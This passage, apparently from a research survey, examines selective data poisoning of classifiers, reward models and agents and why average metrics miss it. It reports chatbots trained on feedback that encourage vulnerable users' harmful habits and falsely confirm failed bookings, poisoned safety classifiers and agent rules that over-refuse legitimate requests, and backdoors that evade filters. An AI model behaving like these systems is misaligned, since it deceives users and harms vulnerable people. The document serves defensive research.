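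Wrong labels on close calls can also arise without an attacker. Wu asked 50 paid annotators to explain choices they had just made, and in 200 cases secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected. The annotators missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised details of the rejected answer. Asking annotators to confirm their earlier votes would therefore probably not catch many errors.

### Selective harm without an attacker

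Training on ratings can produce selective harm even when every rating is sincere. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, another language model played users who told a chatbot therapist about problems such as drinking, gambling or theft, and it rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the chatbot with KTO, treating the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and repeated the cycle several times.

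Most simulated users gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority gave good ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habits. The chatbot received background notes describing this minority as gullible or dependent on it. Even when they made up 2% of users, the trained chatbot encouraged their habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the minority got smaller.

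Nobody designed this behaviour, but it earned the highest ratings because each group got the replies it liked. An aggregate metric is even less useful here than against an attacker. If the average rating from the vulnerable 2% rose from 4 to 9 while the others' stayed the same, the mean for all users would rise by 0.1, and the harm would look like a small improvement.

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on two published benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original's. Even models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored no worse than the original. The benchmarks use general prompts, which rarely contain the cues that set off the harmful replies. A language model acting as judge could recognise the bad advice in the therapy setting, but only if it read conversations like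 those used in training.

The chatbot could also learn from a cue unrelated to vulnerability. In a variant with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for users who rewarded harmful replies and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the distinction faster than before, even though an operator would have no reason to check separately on people who like red.

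Two remedies gave mixed results. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy setting, but it improved the benchmark scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In a ticket-booking setting where the booking tool always failed, this filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely confirming bookings, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking instead, which would be harder to notice.

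These experiments used simulated users, so they show that such behaviour can arise but not how often it does. Some evidence on real users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The study looked for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or dictating messages to a partner. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was more common than severe potential for the other two harms, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more thumbs up than average.

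Training on those votes would therefore reward some of the harmful replies, and most of the harm would occur in a small part of the traffic. But Sharma and colleagues did not test whether such training had caused the replies they found. They also found that flagged conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but say this could be because the mix of users giving feedback changed.

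## Can a system that keeps updating itself be turned against one kind of request?

Many language models work behind a safety classifier, a second model that reads each request and blocks harmful ones. People keep finding new ways past these classifiers, so some developers retrain them on the attacks they catch. This means the classifiers learn from text that attackers wrote. An attacker who could get the classifier to treat legal questions as attacks would stop the weekly assistant from answering them, without changing the assistant or casting any false votes.

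### How Rapid Response works

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that a language model gives harmful help it would normally refuse. People have broken even strong defences against jailbreaks within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, therefore proposed to watch for new jailbreaks and block whole families of them after seeing only a few examples. Their best method has four steps:

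1. The operator finds a jailbreak that got through, for example by reviewing the model's answers afterwards.
2. Another language model writes many variants of it, which keep its style but ask for other harmful things.
3. The operator retrains the classifier on the caught jailbreaks, the variants and a collection of harmless requests.
4. The operator sets the threshold for blocking so that the share of requests refused stays the same as before.

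With one example from each of six families, this cut the success rate of further jailbreaks from those families by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions the classifier had not seen by a factor of more than 15. Without the variants, about 12% of jailbreaks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the generating model made 1,000 attempts at variants per family.

The fourth step relies on an aggregate metric. Suppose the classifier normally refuses 2% of harmless requests, and poisoned retraining makes it block every request on a subject that makes up 1% of traffic. The operator raises the threshold until the overall rate is back at 2%. If the classifier is very confident that requests on the poisoned subject should be blocked, it would keep blocking them and become more lenient about everything else, including some real jailbreaks. The refusal rate would look normal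 because the operator had adjusted the threshold to restore it.

Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how the system worked might find ways to exploit it.

### How 18 submissions can block a subject

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rapid Poison*. They say that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in its own safeguards. Before publishing, they notified the organisations they thought might be affected.

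They retrained Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta with 12 billion parameters, on 6,000 examples. Half were harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For the other half, a generating model expanded 900 caught jailbreaks into 3,000 examples, all labelled as attacks. The attacker could submit jailbreaks but could not change the harmless half or any label. The attacker aimed to get harmless requests of one chosen kind into the half labelled as attacks.

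Poisoning 1% of the whole training set takes 60 examples. Each submission yields about 3.3 examples, so the attacker needs 18 submissions. The true share of poison was somewhat lower than 1% because not every attempt worked. When an operator has caught only one example of a new family, every variant comes from it, so a single poisoned submission could have much more influence than it did here.

Huang and colleagues measured the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the classifier wrongly blocked. They first tested attacks on formats, using questions from MMLU, a standard knowledge test, written as plain text, as multiple-choice questions, or in JSON, HTML or YAML, which programs use to exchange or display text. A clean classifier blocked almost none of them. With 1% poison, the classifier blocked 90.5% of plain-text questions when the attack targeted plain text, and 100%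 of questions in each of the other four formats when the attack targeted that format. The rates were nearly as high on GPQA, a question set that wasn't used to make the poison, so the classifier had learned to react to the layout rather than to particular questions.

Subjects were somewhat harder to target. Huang and colleagues picked five at random from MMLU and attacked them one at a time. The false positive rate reached 98% for professional law, 96% for econometrics, 75% for international law, 73% for machine learning and 47% for high school biology. The average was 77.8%, compared with 4.7% for untargeted subjects. The effect on other subjects varied widely. The attack on professional law also blocked 8% to 28% of questions on international law, but at most 10% of those on unrelated subjects. The attack on econometrics spread to other quantitative subjects.

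A third set of tests targeted requests that mentioned a particular AI assistant. A classifier poisoned against "ChatGPT" blocked 98% of harmless requests containing that name and 19% of those that mentioned Claude instead. In another run, the attack on ChatGPT blocked 95% of its target and less than 12% of requests about Claude or Gemini. An attack on Gemini was less selective, blocking 98% of its target, 47% of requests about Claude and 56% of those about ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues attribute the wider blocking in that run to a smaller batch size, the number of examples the classifier processes before each adjustment. The operator chooses the batch size, so an attacker cannot fully control how selective the attack is.

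### Are narrower attacks harder to notice?

Huang and colleagues argue that the narrower the target, the less likely the operator is to notice. The dilution formula from earlier shows when this is true. For a subject with 1% of the traffic and the average figures above, the overall false positive rate rises by:

0.01 × 77.8 + 0.99 × 4.7 = 0.78 + 4.65 ≈ 5.4 points

Most of the rise comes from requests outside the target, so choosing a smaller subject would hardly help the attacker. If the subject made up 0.1% of the traffic, the rise would still be 4.8 points.

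The table shows the same calculation for other attacks. All of them used 1% poison except the attack on coding tasks, for which Huang and colleagues do not state a rate. We calculated the last column and the averages over other formats from their results.

| Target | Blocked in the target | Blocked elsewhere | Requests used for "elsewhere" | Rise in the overall rate if the target is 1% of traffic |
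|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice format | 100% | 14.3% | Other formats | 15.2 points |
| Five subjects (average) | 77.8% | 4.7% | Other subjects | 5.4 points |
| JSON format | 100% | 3.6% | Other formats | 4.6 points |
| Requests naming Gemini | 98% | under 1% | Ordinary WildChat requests | under 2 points |
| HTML format | 100% | 0.2% | Other formats | 1.2 points |
| YAML format | 100% | 0.1% | Other formats | 1.1 points |
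| Coding tasks | 100% | 0% | Ordinary WildChat requests | 1.0 point |

We left out the plain-text attack, which blocked only 0.9% of questions in other formats, because most real requests are plain text and blocking them would be obvious at once.

A clean classifier blocks few harmless requests, so a rise is easier to detect than it was for the weekly assistant, which had a 10% error rate. If the normal rate is 1%, an operator could detect a rise of 5.4 points by checking about 70 harmless requests, with the same chances of a false alarm and of a miss as before. Detecting the attacks on HTML, YAML and coding tasks would take roughly 600 to 800 checks. That is still practical, but ordinary drift in what users ask could hide a rise this small. The clean classifier's false positive rate ranged from 0.8% to 3.2% across four collections of everyday requests, so drift could move the average by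 more than a point. If coding tasks made up only 0.1% of traffic, the operator would need about 63,000 checks even without drift.

Huang and colleagues' claim therefore holds only for attacks that don't spread beyond their target. The 4.7% figure may exaggerate how visible the attacks on subjects would be in practice, because it comes from exam questions on other subjects, which resemble the poison more closely than most real requests do. This resemblance mattered in the attacks on names, which blocked many requests about rival assistants but under 1% of ordinary ones.

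### Why contrasting examples keep the damage narrow

The choice of poisoned examples strongly affected how far the blocking spread. When Huang and colleagues used simple questions about ChatGPT as poison, the classifier blocked 98% of requests about ChatGPT but also 70% of those about Claude. These questions differ from the operator's harmless examples in their topic (AI assistants), their style, and their use of the word "ChatGPT". The classifier can use any of these differences to separate the two groups, and a question about Claude shares most of them.

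The figure for Claude fell to 19% when the poison consisted of ordinary WildChat requests with "ChatGPT" added. The training set then contained some WildChat requests labelled harmless and others labelled as attacks, and the only consistent difference between them was the word "ChatGPT". A classifier that blocked requests for any other reason would get many of the harmless examples wrong.

Correct examples near a target held decision boundaries in place in the same way. Here the operator supplies those examples. They protect other users, but they also keep the average low, which makes the attack harder to detect. Adding a larger amount of general harmless data would probably strengthen both effects. To counter the poison itself, the operator would need harmless examples that mention ChatGPT, and so would have to guess the target.

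### The indiscriminate version

Huang and colleagues also tried to make the classifier block harmless requests of every kind, with poisoned examples making up 1%, 5%, 10%, 12.5% or 16.7% of the training set. A simple version of the attack became much weaker at 5% and below, so they chose poisoned examples that covered as many common phrases as possible. They report that this kept the attack effective even at 1%.

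The paper's figures for this version conflict. Its introduction gives a false positive rate of up to 88% with 1% poison, while its description of the results gives 39% to 50% with 5%. Five times as much poison should not do less damage, so the 88% may belong to one of the higher poisoning rates. The 39% to 50% range is safer to use because the paper also reports the clean classifier's rate on the same four collections (0.8% to 3.2%).

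On those numbers, the indiscriminate attack needed about 90 submissions to block somewhat under half of all harmless requests, while the attack on HTML needed 18 to block all requests in that format. The indiscriminate attack does far more harm in total, but an operator who checked ten ordinary requests would very probably notice it and withdraw the update. The attack on HTML might stay in place for weeks.

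### Two defences

The first defence screens submissions by having a language model inspect each caught jailbreak before the system expands it. The model wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean submissions and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones. The miss rate was highest, at 24.1%, for the coding attack, which is also one of the hardest to see in an average. If each submission has the same chance of getting through, an attacker who needs 18 accepted would have to send about 75 for the coding attack, or about 175 at the average miss rate. The number of flagged submissions should itself alert the operator.

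Huang and colleagues also tried cleaning the flagged submissions instead of discarding them, so that the operator could still learn from the jailbreaks they contained. But cleaning removed everything in 35% of cases and left some of the attacker's additions in 56%.

The second defence replaces the generating model with one that resists manipulation better. Huang and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, against the attack on professional law, and the false positive rate on legal questions fell from 98% to 0%. This is the best result for any defence in the study, but it covers only one subject and one model. It also doesn't show whether the classifier learns as much about real jailbreaks from the new model's variants.

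The strong results depend on misleading the generating model. When the researchers only inserted the target name into the submitted jailbreaks, false positives on the three assistants' names reached just 6% to 9.5%.

In a workshop version of the paper, Huang and colleagues concluded that the vulnerability "is not inevitable" in every system of this kind. They are more pessimistic in the later version. They note that their attacks used fixed, handwritten text, and that other researchers have since defeated SecAlign and similar defences with attacks that adapt to the target. They expect automated methods to find a way to mislead any generating model, though they did not run an adaptive attack themselves. They also suspect that a simpler model built only for paraphrasing would be harder to mislead but would write worse variants.

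### Agents that write their own rules

An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a messaging service or a web browser, to carry out tasks. Some agents improve by writing down lessons from past tasks and consulting them later. These lessons are text and don't change the model's parameters, but a bad lesson can still affect one kind of task for a long time.

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied a defence called SED, which writes a security rule whenever it judges that an agent has done something harmful. They tested it in a simulated workplace chat service. After one poisoned episode, SED learned an overly broad rule about adding people to channels. Over ten runs, the agent's success on legitimate requests to add or invite people fell from 50 out of 50 to 18 out of 50, or 36%. In a second batch of ten runs, it fell to 52%.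 The agent still succeeded every time on unrelated tasks, and it still blocked the original attack in all 60 trials.

An operator who measured only security would have seen a perfect score. If membership requests were 1% of the agent's work, the average success rate would have fallen by only 0.64 points. The evidence that other tasks were unaffected is weak. It comes from four tasks repeated ten times. Even if those 40 trials were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

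As the agent handled more ordinary requests, its success on the affected tasks partly recovered, to between 60% and 65%, but the rule stayed in memory. The attack also worked on a second agent, though less consistently. It failed on three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3, because they never took the harmful action that SED was supposed to learn from.

Noor and Jiang tried two remedies, starting from the batch with 52% success. Showing SED a similar but legitimate request alongside the harmful one raised success to 82%. The other remedy was an automatic check before SED could save a rule, which generated legitimate requests of the same kind and tested whether the rule would block them. It raised success to 88%. On the second agent, adding the legitimate request worked better than the check (72% against 60%), so neither remedy is clearly better. Some refusals remained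 even when the rule was correctly worded, because the agent applied it too cautiously.

The check resembles Reject On Negative Impact, which missed focused attacks on spam filters because its sample of old mail rarely contained anything like the target email. Noor and Jiang could generate relevant test cases because a written rule specifies the actions it covers, but a retrained classifier comes with no such description of what it has learned.

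Noor and Jiang cite similar results for Membrane, another defence that learns from attacks. With 20% of its memory poisoned, the success rate of attacks rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. They also found that, even without an attacker, SED sometimes judged legitimate but sensitive actions to be harmful, such as adding an internal colleague, and wrote restrictive rules as a result. They did not measure how often this happens.

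Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, planted a backdoor in agents that learn general skills rather than security rules. Across twelve combinations of learning method and test, the agents performed the attacker's chosen action on 79.6% of tasks that contained the trigger. Their accuracy on clean tasks was on average 1.1 points below that of unpoisoned agents. The difference ranged from 5.9 points below to 1.4 points above, so an operator might have noticed a few of the attacks.

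In one test where the aim was to make answers wrong, accuracy on clean questions was 86.2%, compared with 86.0% without poison, but it fell to 19.6% when the trigger was present. In the twelve main tests, the agents instead added the attacker's action to an otherwise normal answer, and accuracy on triggered tasks was never more than 3.3 points below accuracy on clean ones. Even an operator who had guessed the trigger and measured accuracy on those tasks would have found little wrong, because accuracy did not measure the harmful added action.

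## Do filters that inspect the training data find selective poison?

An operator who can't see an attack in a model's average performance can look for it in the training data. A filter scores each training example for suspiciousness, and the operator removes the highest-scoring examples before training on the rest. Reject On Negative Impact, the spam filter defence, scored each message by how it affected the classification of other mail. Most later filters compare each example with the rest of the training data. They rely on poison being rare and unlike the examples around it. Selective poison is rare in the full training set, but it can outnumber the legitimate examples in the attacked slice.

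### How four filters work

Jagielski and colleagues tested their attacks on subgroups against four well-known filters. TRIM and SEVER are meant to stop indiscriminate poisoning, while activation clustering and spectral signatures are meant to stop backdoors.

TRIM looks for examples with a high loss, which the model fits badly:

1. Train a model on all the data.
2. Calculate its loss on every training example.
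3. Set aside the m examples with the highest loss, where m is the number of poisoned examples the operator expects.
4. Retrain on the rest, then recalculate the loss on every example, including those set aside.
5. Repeat until two rounds in a row set aside the same examples, or until a fixed number of rounds is over.

TRIM assumes that a model trained mostly on honest data will fit the poison badly.

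SEVER filters examples by their gradients, which describe how training on each example would change the model's parameters. It trains a model, subtracts the average gradient from each example's gradient, and finds the direction in which the results vary most. It then deletes the examples that lie farthest along that direction, retrains and repeats. SEVER assumes that poisoned examples pull the model unusually hard in a shared direction.

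Activation clustering takes all the training examples with the same label and splits them into two clusters based on their activations, the numbers that a network's later layers produce for each example. It treats the smaller cluster as suspect. If an attacker has labelled some dogs as cats, the dogs should form a small cluster apart from the real cats.

Spectral signatures also examines one label at a time, but applies a calculation like SEVER's to the activations. It finds the direction in which they vary most and deletes the examples farthest along it. This works if the poison causes much of the variation within its label.

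### Twenty honest points and thirty poisoned ones

Jagielski and colleagues use an artificial data set to illustrate how TRIM can fail. The data set has three groups of 20 honest points each, and the attacker adds 30 points with the wrong label to the second group. When the researchers trained a logistic regression model on all 90 points and applied TRIM, the filter wrongly identified honest points in the second group as the attack, and removing them made the damage worse. SEVER gave similar results.

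To keep the arithmetic simple, we use a model that treats each group separately instead of logistic regression. In the second group, 30 of the 50 labels are wrong, so the best-fitting model gives the wrong label a probability of 60%. The loss on a point is −log of the probability the model gives its label, which is 0.92 for each honest point in the group (−log 0.4) and 0.51 for each poisoned one (−log 0.6). In the other two groups all the labels agree, so the loss is close to zero. If the operator tells TRIM to remove 30 points, it removes all 20 honest points in the second group and only 10 of the poisoned ones. Only wrong labels remain in that group, so the retrained model's confidence in the wrong answer rises from 60% to nearly 100%.

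SEVER makes the same mistake. In this model, the size of a point's gradient is 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the point's label. That size is 0.6 for the honest points in the second group and 0.4 for the poisoned ones, so the honest points stand out more.

Suppose the attacker had instead spread the 30 points evenly, with 10 in each group. The model would then give the right label a probability of 67% in every group. The loss would be 0.41 on honest points and 1.10 on poisoned ones, so TRIM would remove exactly the 30 poisoned points. Poison makes up a third of the whole training set in both attacks, but only the indiscriminate attack leaves honest points in the majority in every group.

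In this simple model, TRIM fails exactly when the attack works, because once there are enough wrong labels to reverse a group's answer, the honest points have the higher loss. Real models don't treat groups as entirely separate, so the filters may do better or worse in practice.

### Results on faces and reviews

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM and SEVER on the smaller of their two face models, in which they had retrained only the last layer. The table gives target damage in percentage points for four clusters of faces, with two poisoned examples for every honest one in the cluster.

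| Cluster | No filter | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

On average, TRIM cut the damage from 33 points to 12, and SEVER cut it to about 18. This is much better than the three-group arithmetic predicts, since poison outnumbered honest examples in every cluster. One likely reason is that a model with only its last layer retrained is fairly rigid, so correctly labelled faces elsewhere keep the loss on the poison high. That can't be the whole explanation, because on film reviews TRIM did not reduce the damage at all in the smaller model, which was also only partly retrained. In the larger model, it reduced the damage by only about 8%.

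The rise from 24 to 26 points in the fourth cluster shows that TRIM gave no protection there. The rise is too small to show that TRIM did harm, because two points amount to roughly one photograph in an average cluster of about 60 test photographs.

The filters were also unreliable when honest examples were in the majority. With one poisoned example for every two honest ones, TRIM removed nearly all the damage in the first cluster, but in the second it removed none of the 12 points of damage, and SEVER left 13. Jagielski and colleagues had given both filters the exact number of poisoned examples, which no real operator would know. On the other hand, their attacker did not try to evade the filters.

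They tested the two backdoor filters on the worst-hit cluster of faces and of reviews:

| Data | Filter | Share of poison found | Share of training data removed | Target damage before (points) | Target damage after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
| Reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
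| Reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

On the faces, activation clustering found every poisoned example, but most of the damage to the target cluster remained. The filter deleted around 1,800 photographs, a quarter of the training set, to remove a few dozen poisoned ones. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to this loss of data, which also raised the error rate outside the target cluster by 3.8 percentage points. Faces with the same label probably fall into two groups for ordinary reasons, such as age or lighting, and the poison happened to be in the smaller one.

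Spectral signatures did no better than chance on the reviews. The filter removed 13.3% of the poison, while deleting a random 15% of the training data would remove 15% of it on average. Perhaps the poison was too small a part of its class to determine the direction in which activations varied most.

### Auditing labels with an outside model

Both backdoor filters read the activations of a model that has already trained on the poisoned labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested whether this makes the poison harder to find. They used an attack called FLIP, which changes 1,500 of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 (3%) but none of the images. In one version, it mostly relabels dogs as cats, and the trained model then calls a dog a cat whenever the image carries a faint wave pattern. This is a backdoor, but its poison is concentrated in one class,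 as in a selective attack, with about 28% of all dog images given a wrong label.

One of their audits compares each image's label with the labels of its 20 nearest neighbours. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned example above a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The audit scored 0.546 when it used the poisoned model's activations to find neighbours, 0.967 with those of DINOv2, a public image model not trained on these labels, and 0.995 with those of a copy of the victim model trained on clean labels. Training on the wrong labels had apparently brought the mislabelled dogs' activations close to those of cats, so the dogs' labels matched those of their neighbours.

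The older filters therefore delete many correctly labelled images along with the poison. To catch 90% of the poison in a version of the attack that relabels trucks as deer, an operator would have to delete 8,630 correctly labelled images with activation clustering, or 11,145 with spectral signatures. Dey and Islam's best audit, which uses DINOv2 to compare each image with the average of every class, deleted 69 correctly labelled images. After retraining, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 0.2%.

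The dog attack's success rate fell only from 94.7% to 24.3%. In DINOv2's feature space, at least half of the nearest neighbours of 265 dog images were cats, so an attacker could relabel those dogs as cats without making them conspicuous. No truck image had deer for at least half of its nearest neighbours.

Unlike Jagielski and colleagues, Dey and Islam also tested an attacker who adapted to the filter. This attacker had the defender's scoring program and changed only labels that the program would not score as suspicious. In the dog attack, the class-average audit found just 1.4% of the wrong labels. The neighbour audit, which had done worse against the original attack, found 58.5% of them. But finding more wrong labels hardly improved the retrained model. In a three-run comparison, deleting suspicious images lowered the attack's success rate by only 4 to 5 percentage points, whichever audit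 the operator used.

This stealth made the attacks less effective. The results imply that the adapted attacks succeeded only about 20% to 30% of the time even with no audit, compared with 94.7% for the original. A filter can therefore limit an attacker who knows about it, even if it finds little of the poison.

An outside model does not solve the majority problem. The neighbour audit treats the most common label in each neighbourhood as correct, and Dey and Islam note that wrong labels close together start to make one another harder to detect. If an attacker mislabelled most of the images of one breed of dog, the audit would probably flag the correctly labelled ones, however good the outside model was. The FLIP attack left most dog images correctly labelled, so these experiments don't test this case. DINOv2 had also learned from web images much like those in CIFAR-10, so it might help less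 with other kinds of image, such as medical scans.

### Poisoned preferences

A label audit looks for wrong labels, but an attacker can poison preference data even when every annotator votes honestly. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes BadReward, an attack of this kind on image generators. The attacker submits pairs of pictures for annotators to compare, for example a good picture of fruit and a worse one. Tiny changes to the good picture's pixels make the encoder, the part of the system that turns images into numbers, represent it as a picture of strawberries. The annotators choose the better picture, and the generator learns to draw strawberries whenever somebody asks for fruit. The attacker has to know which encoder the developer uses.

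The triggers are ordinary words such as "fruit" or "CEO", so the attack is in effect selective. With 2% of all training pairs poisoned, the share of one generator's fruit pictures that contained strawberries rose from 6% to 97%, and the share of its CEO pictures that showed a bald CEO rose from 9% to 92%. Two standard quality scores on ordinary requests changed by less than 1%. People who inspected the altered pictures for anything odd flagged fewer than 1% of the pairs.

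Duan and colleagues tried six statistical detectors on the poisoned pairs, with thresholds set to give a chosen false positive rate on clean pairs. At a rate of 5%, the best detector found 23.8% of the poison. It measured how far the encoder's description of the preferred picture lay from the usual range. This result may overstate its ability, because the poisoned pictures came from different image generators than most of the clean ones, which could have made them easier to detect. Detectors based on a clean reward model's scores found at most 8.6%. Three of the six found less than 5%, which is worse than flagging pairs at random. At a false positive rate of 1%, none found more than 6.4%.

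In a set of 10,000 pairs with 200 poisoned, the best detector would remove about 48 poisoned pairs and 490 honest ones. Poison would still make up 1.6% of the remaining pairs. In a simpler version of the fruit attack, in which the attacker also controlled the votes, 1.5% was enough to produce the largest shift in the reward model's scores. Duan and colleagues designed the attack to get past human annotators but did not adapt it to these detectors, so an attacker who knew about the detectors might evade them even more often.

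Shi, Xie and colleagues (*SAFER*, 2026) inspect preference data by subject matter instead of looking for statistical oddities. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a reward model for text. This kind of network translates a model's activations into a long list of features that people can often interpret, with only a few active at a time. They picked out 32 features related to safety, such as content that promotes harm, and used them to score each preference pair by how much safer the preferred answer looks than the rejected one.

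The scores were useful to attackers. Reversing the 5% of pairs with the highest scores lowered the larger reward model's result on a safety test from 94.9 to 75.1, while its result on ordinary chat rose from 89.1 to 90.5. Reversing a random 5% lowered the safety result by about one point and the chat result by more than four. As a defence, Shi and colleagues removed the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores from the original data, and the safety result rose from 94.9 to 96.5.

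That test removed ordinary noise, not planted poison. The method might well find this attack, because reversing a pair also reverses the sign of its score. Pairs that an attacker took from the top of the ranking and reversed would move to the bottom, where the operator deletes first. But the features would then come from a reward model trained on poisoned data, so they might be less reliable. The operator must also decide in advance to look at safety. An attack on legal advice would require features related to law, and possibly ones that distinguish right filing deadlines from wrong ones.

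### Attacks with no trigger to find

Some tools search the finished model for a trigger instead of filtering the data. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these tools on about 800 backdoored language models. In these tests, the defender can examine the model's parameters and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean model for comparison.

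The simplest tool worked best. It added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to about 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, so the tests show only that the tool can recognise a trigger among the candidates it is given. Searches that used gradients to construct a trigger found general-purpose jailbreaks and never recovered the planted trigger.

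A purely selective attack has no such string. One attack in ToxScreen comes close to this, making a model write negatively about Elon Musk when he is the subject, with no added word or phrase. Under the strongest versions, models did so in 55% to 100% of answers that discussed him, depending on the model, and almost never wrote negatively about him otherwise. Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest attack in their collection, because a search for trigger words would miss it, as would a defender who doesn't already suspect the target.

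*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) proposes a detector that has the same limitation. The detector uses a sparse autoencoder to recognise inputs that someone has altered to reverse a reward model's preference, for example by adding a trigger. Its classifier learns from normal inputs and altered copies, but in a selective attack the harmful answers come from normal inputs.

Filtering the data can be just as hard when it contains no honest examples of the targeted task. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, fine-tuned 12 language models on 1,000 honest examples from 20 tasks, plus 10 poisoned examples of another task, such as writing a poem from a title. Each poisoned answer included a name, place, animal or year chosen by the attacker. Eleven of the 12 models, each in its most vulnerable setting, put the attacker's content into more than 70% of new poems. On other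 tasks, such content appeared in about 0.5% of answers on average.

The ten poisoned examples made up about 1% of this training set, but they were its only poems. A filter therefore has no honest poems to compare them with, and there is nothing wrong with a poem mentioning Guatemala. The ten examples might look unusual next to the other tasks, but so would ten honest examples of any rare task, and a filter that deleted every small group would remove those too. To find the attack, an operator would have to ask the finished model for many poems and notice how often they mentioned Guatemala.

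## Does watching each kind of request separately solve the problem?

A simple form of monitoring by slice is to ask a model for many poems and count how many mention Guatemala. More generally, the operator divides requests into fixed categories, such as legal questions, recipes and code. Every week, reviewers whom the attacker can't influence check some answers in each category, and the operator investigates any category whose error rate has risen. For the weekly assistant, checking about eight legal answers would reveal the attack on legal questions, while detecting it from the overall average would take 35,000 answers.

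Experiments confirm that overall measures miss changes in small groups. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) trained a model on simulated loan applications, then changed the approval rule for one subgroup. They tested four standard detectors that monitor a model's overall errors. All four were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10% of the data or more, but none did well on smaller subgroups.

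### Adding up small rises

A large rise in errors shows up in a single week's sample, but a smaller one may not. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the excess errors from week to week:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of wrong answers in week t's sample, μ₀ is the number expected in an ordinary week, and k is an allowance for chance variation. Sₜ is the running total, which starts at 0 and can't fall below it. According to JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts*, the chart signals a change when Sₜ exceeds a limit, h.

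Suppose reviewers check 20 legal answers a week. The normal error rate is 10%, so μ₀ is 2. The operator wants to detect a rise to 20%, or 4 wrong answers, and sets k to half the difference, which is 1. The total then grows only in weeks with more than three wrong answers. Let h be 6, and suppose that an attack raises the error rate to 25% from week 5:

| Week | Wrong answers out of 20 (xₜ) | Running total (Sₜ) |
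|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (attack begins) | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 (alarm) |

No single week in this series is unusual. If the operator watches 100 slices, about one of them will have six or more wrong answers in an ordinary week.

The software company SAS advises choosing h and k so that the average wait for an alarm is long in normal conditions and short after a real change. We calculated that, without an attack, the chart above gives a false alarm about once in 1,800 weeks. After a rise to 25%, it takes four weeks on average to raise an alarm. A rule that raises an alarm whenever a single week has eight or more wrong answers has a similar false alarm rate but takes about ten weeks to detect the same rise.

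A rate as low as one false alarm in 1,800 weeks per chart makes sense because 100 such charts together produce one every 18 weeks. SigmaXL, another software company, uses an example setting that gives one false alarm per 370 samples. With 100 slices at that setting, the operator would have a false alarm roughly every four weeks.

### Subgroups of hospital patients

Feng and colleagues adapted the CUSUM chart to software that predicts which patients will return to hospital. For each subgroup of patients and each possible starting date, their method adds up how far the predictions have fallen short of the required accuracy since that date. It then compares the largest total with a single limit. They set this limit so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period stays fixed, however many subgroups there are.

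They name three weaknesses. The method's power depends on how well the chosen subgroups overlap with the one actually affected. The hospital must collect extra data beforehand to measure the software's normal accuracy in each subgroup. It must also correct for testing many subgroups repeatedly.

The second weakness would mean a lot of reviewing for the assistant's operator. To know a slice's normal error rate to within 2 percentage points, the operator needs about 900 reviewed answers. For 100 slices that is 90,000 answers, or 45 weeks of work at 2,000 a week. A margin of 4 points would take about 11 weeks.

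Feng and colleagues compared their methods in simulations where patients' risk of returning suddenly rose. The rise affected all patients, a monitored subgroup, or a group that didn't match any monitored subgroup. Whether the average or the subgroup method detected the rise faster depended on how widespread it was and whether it stayed within a known subgroup. But their subgroups contained 35% to 40% of patients, so averaging diluted a change in one subgroup much less than it would for a slice with 1% of traffic. Slice monitoring should have a larger advantage for such a small slice, if the categories match the attack.

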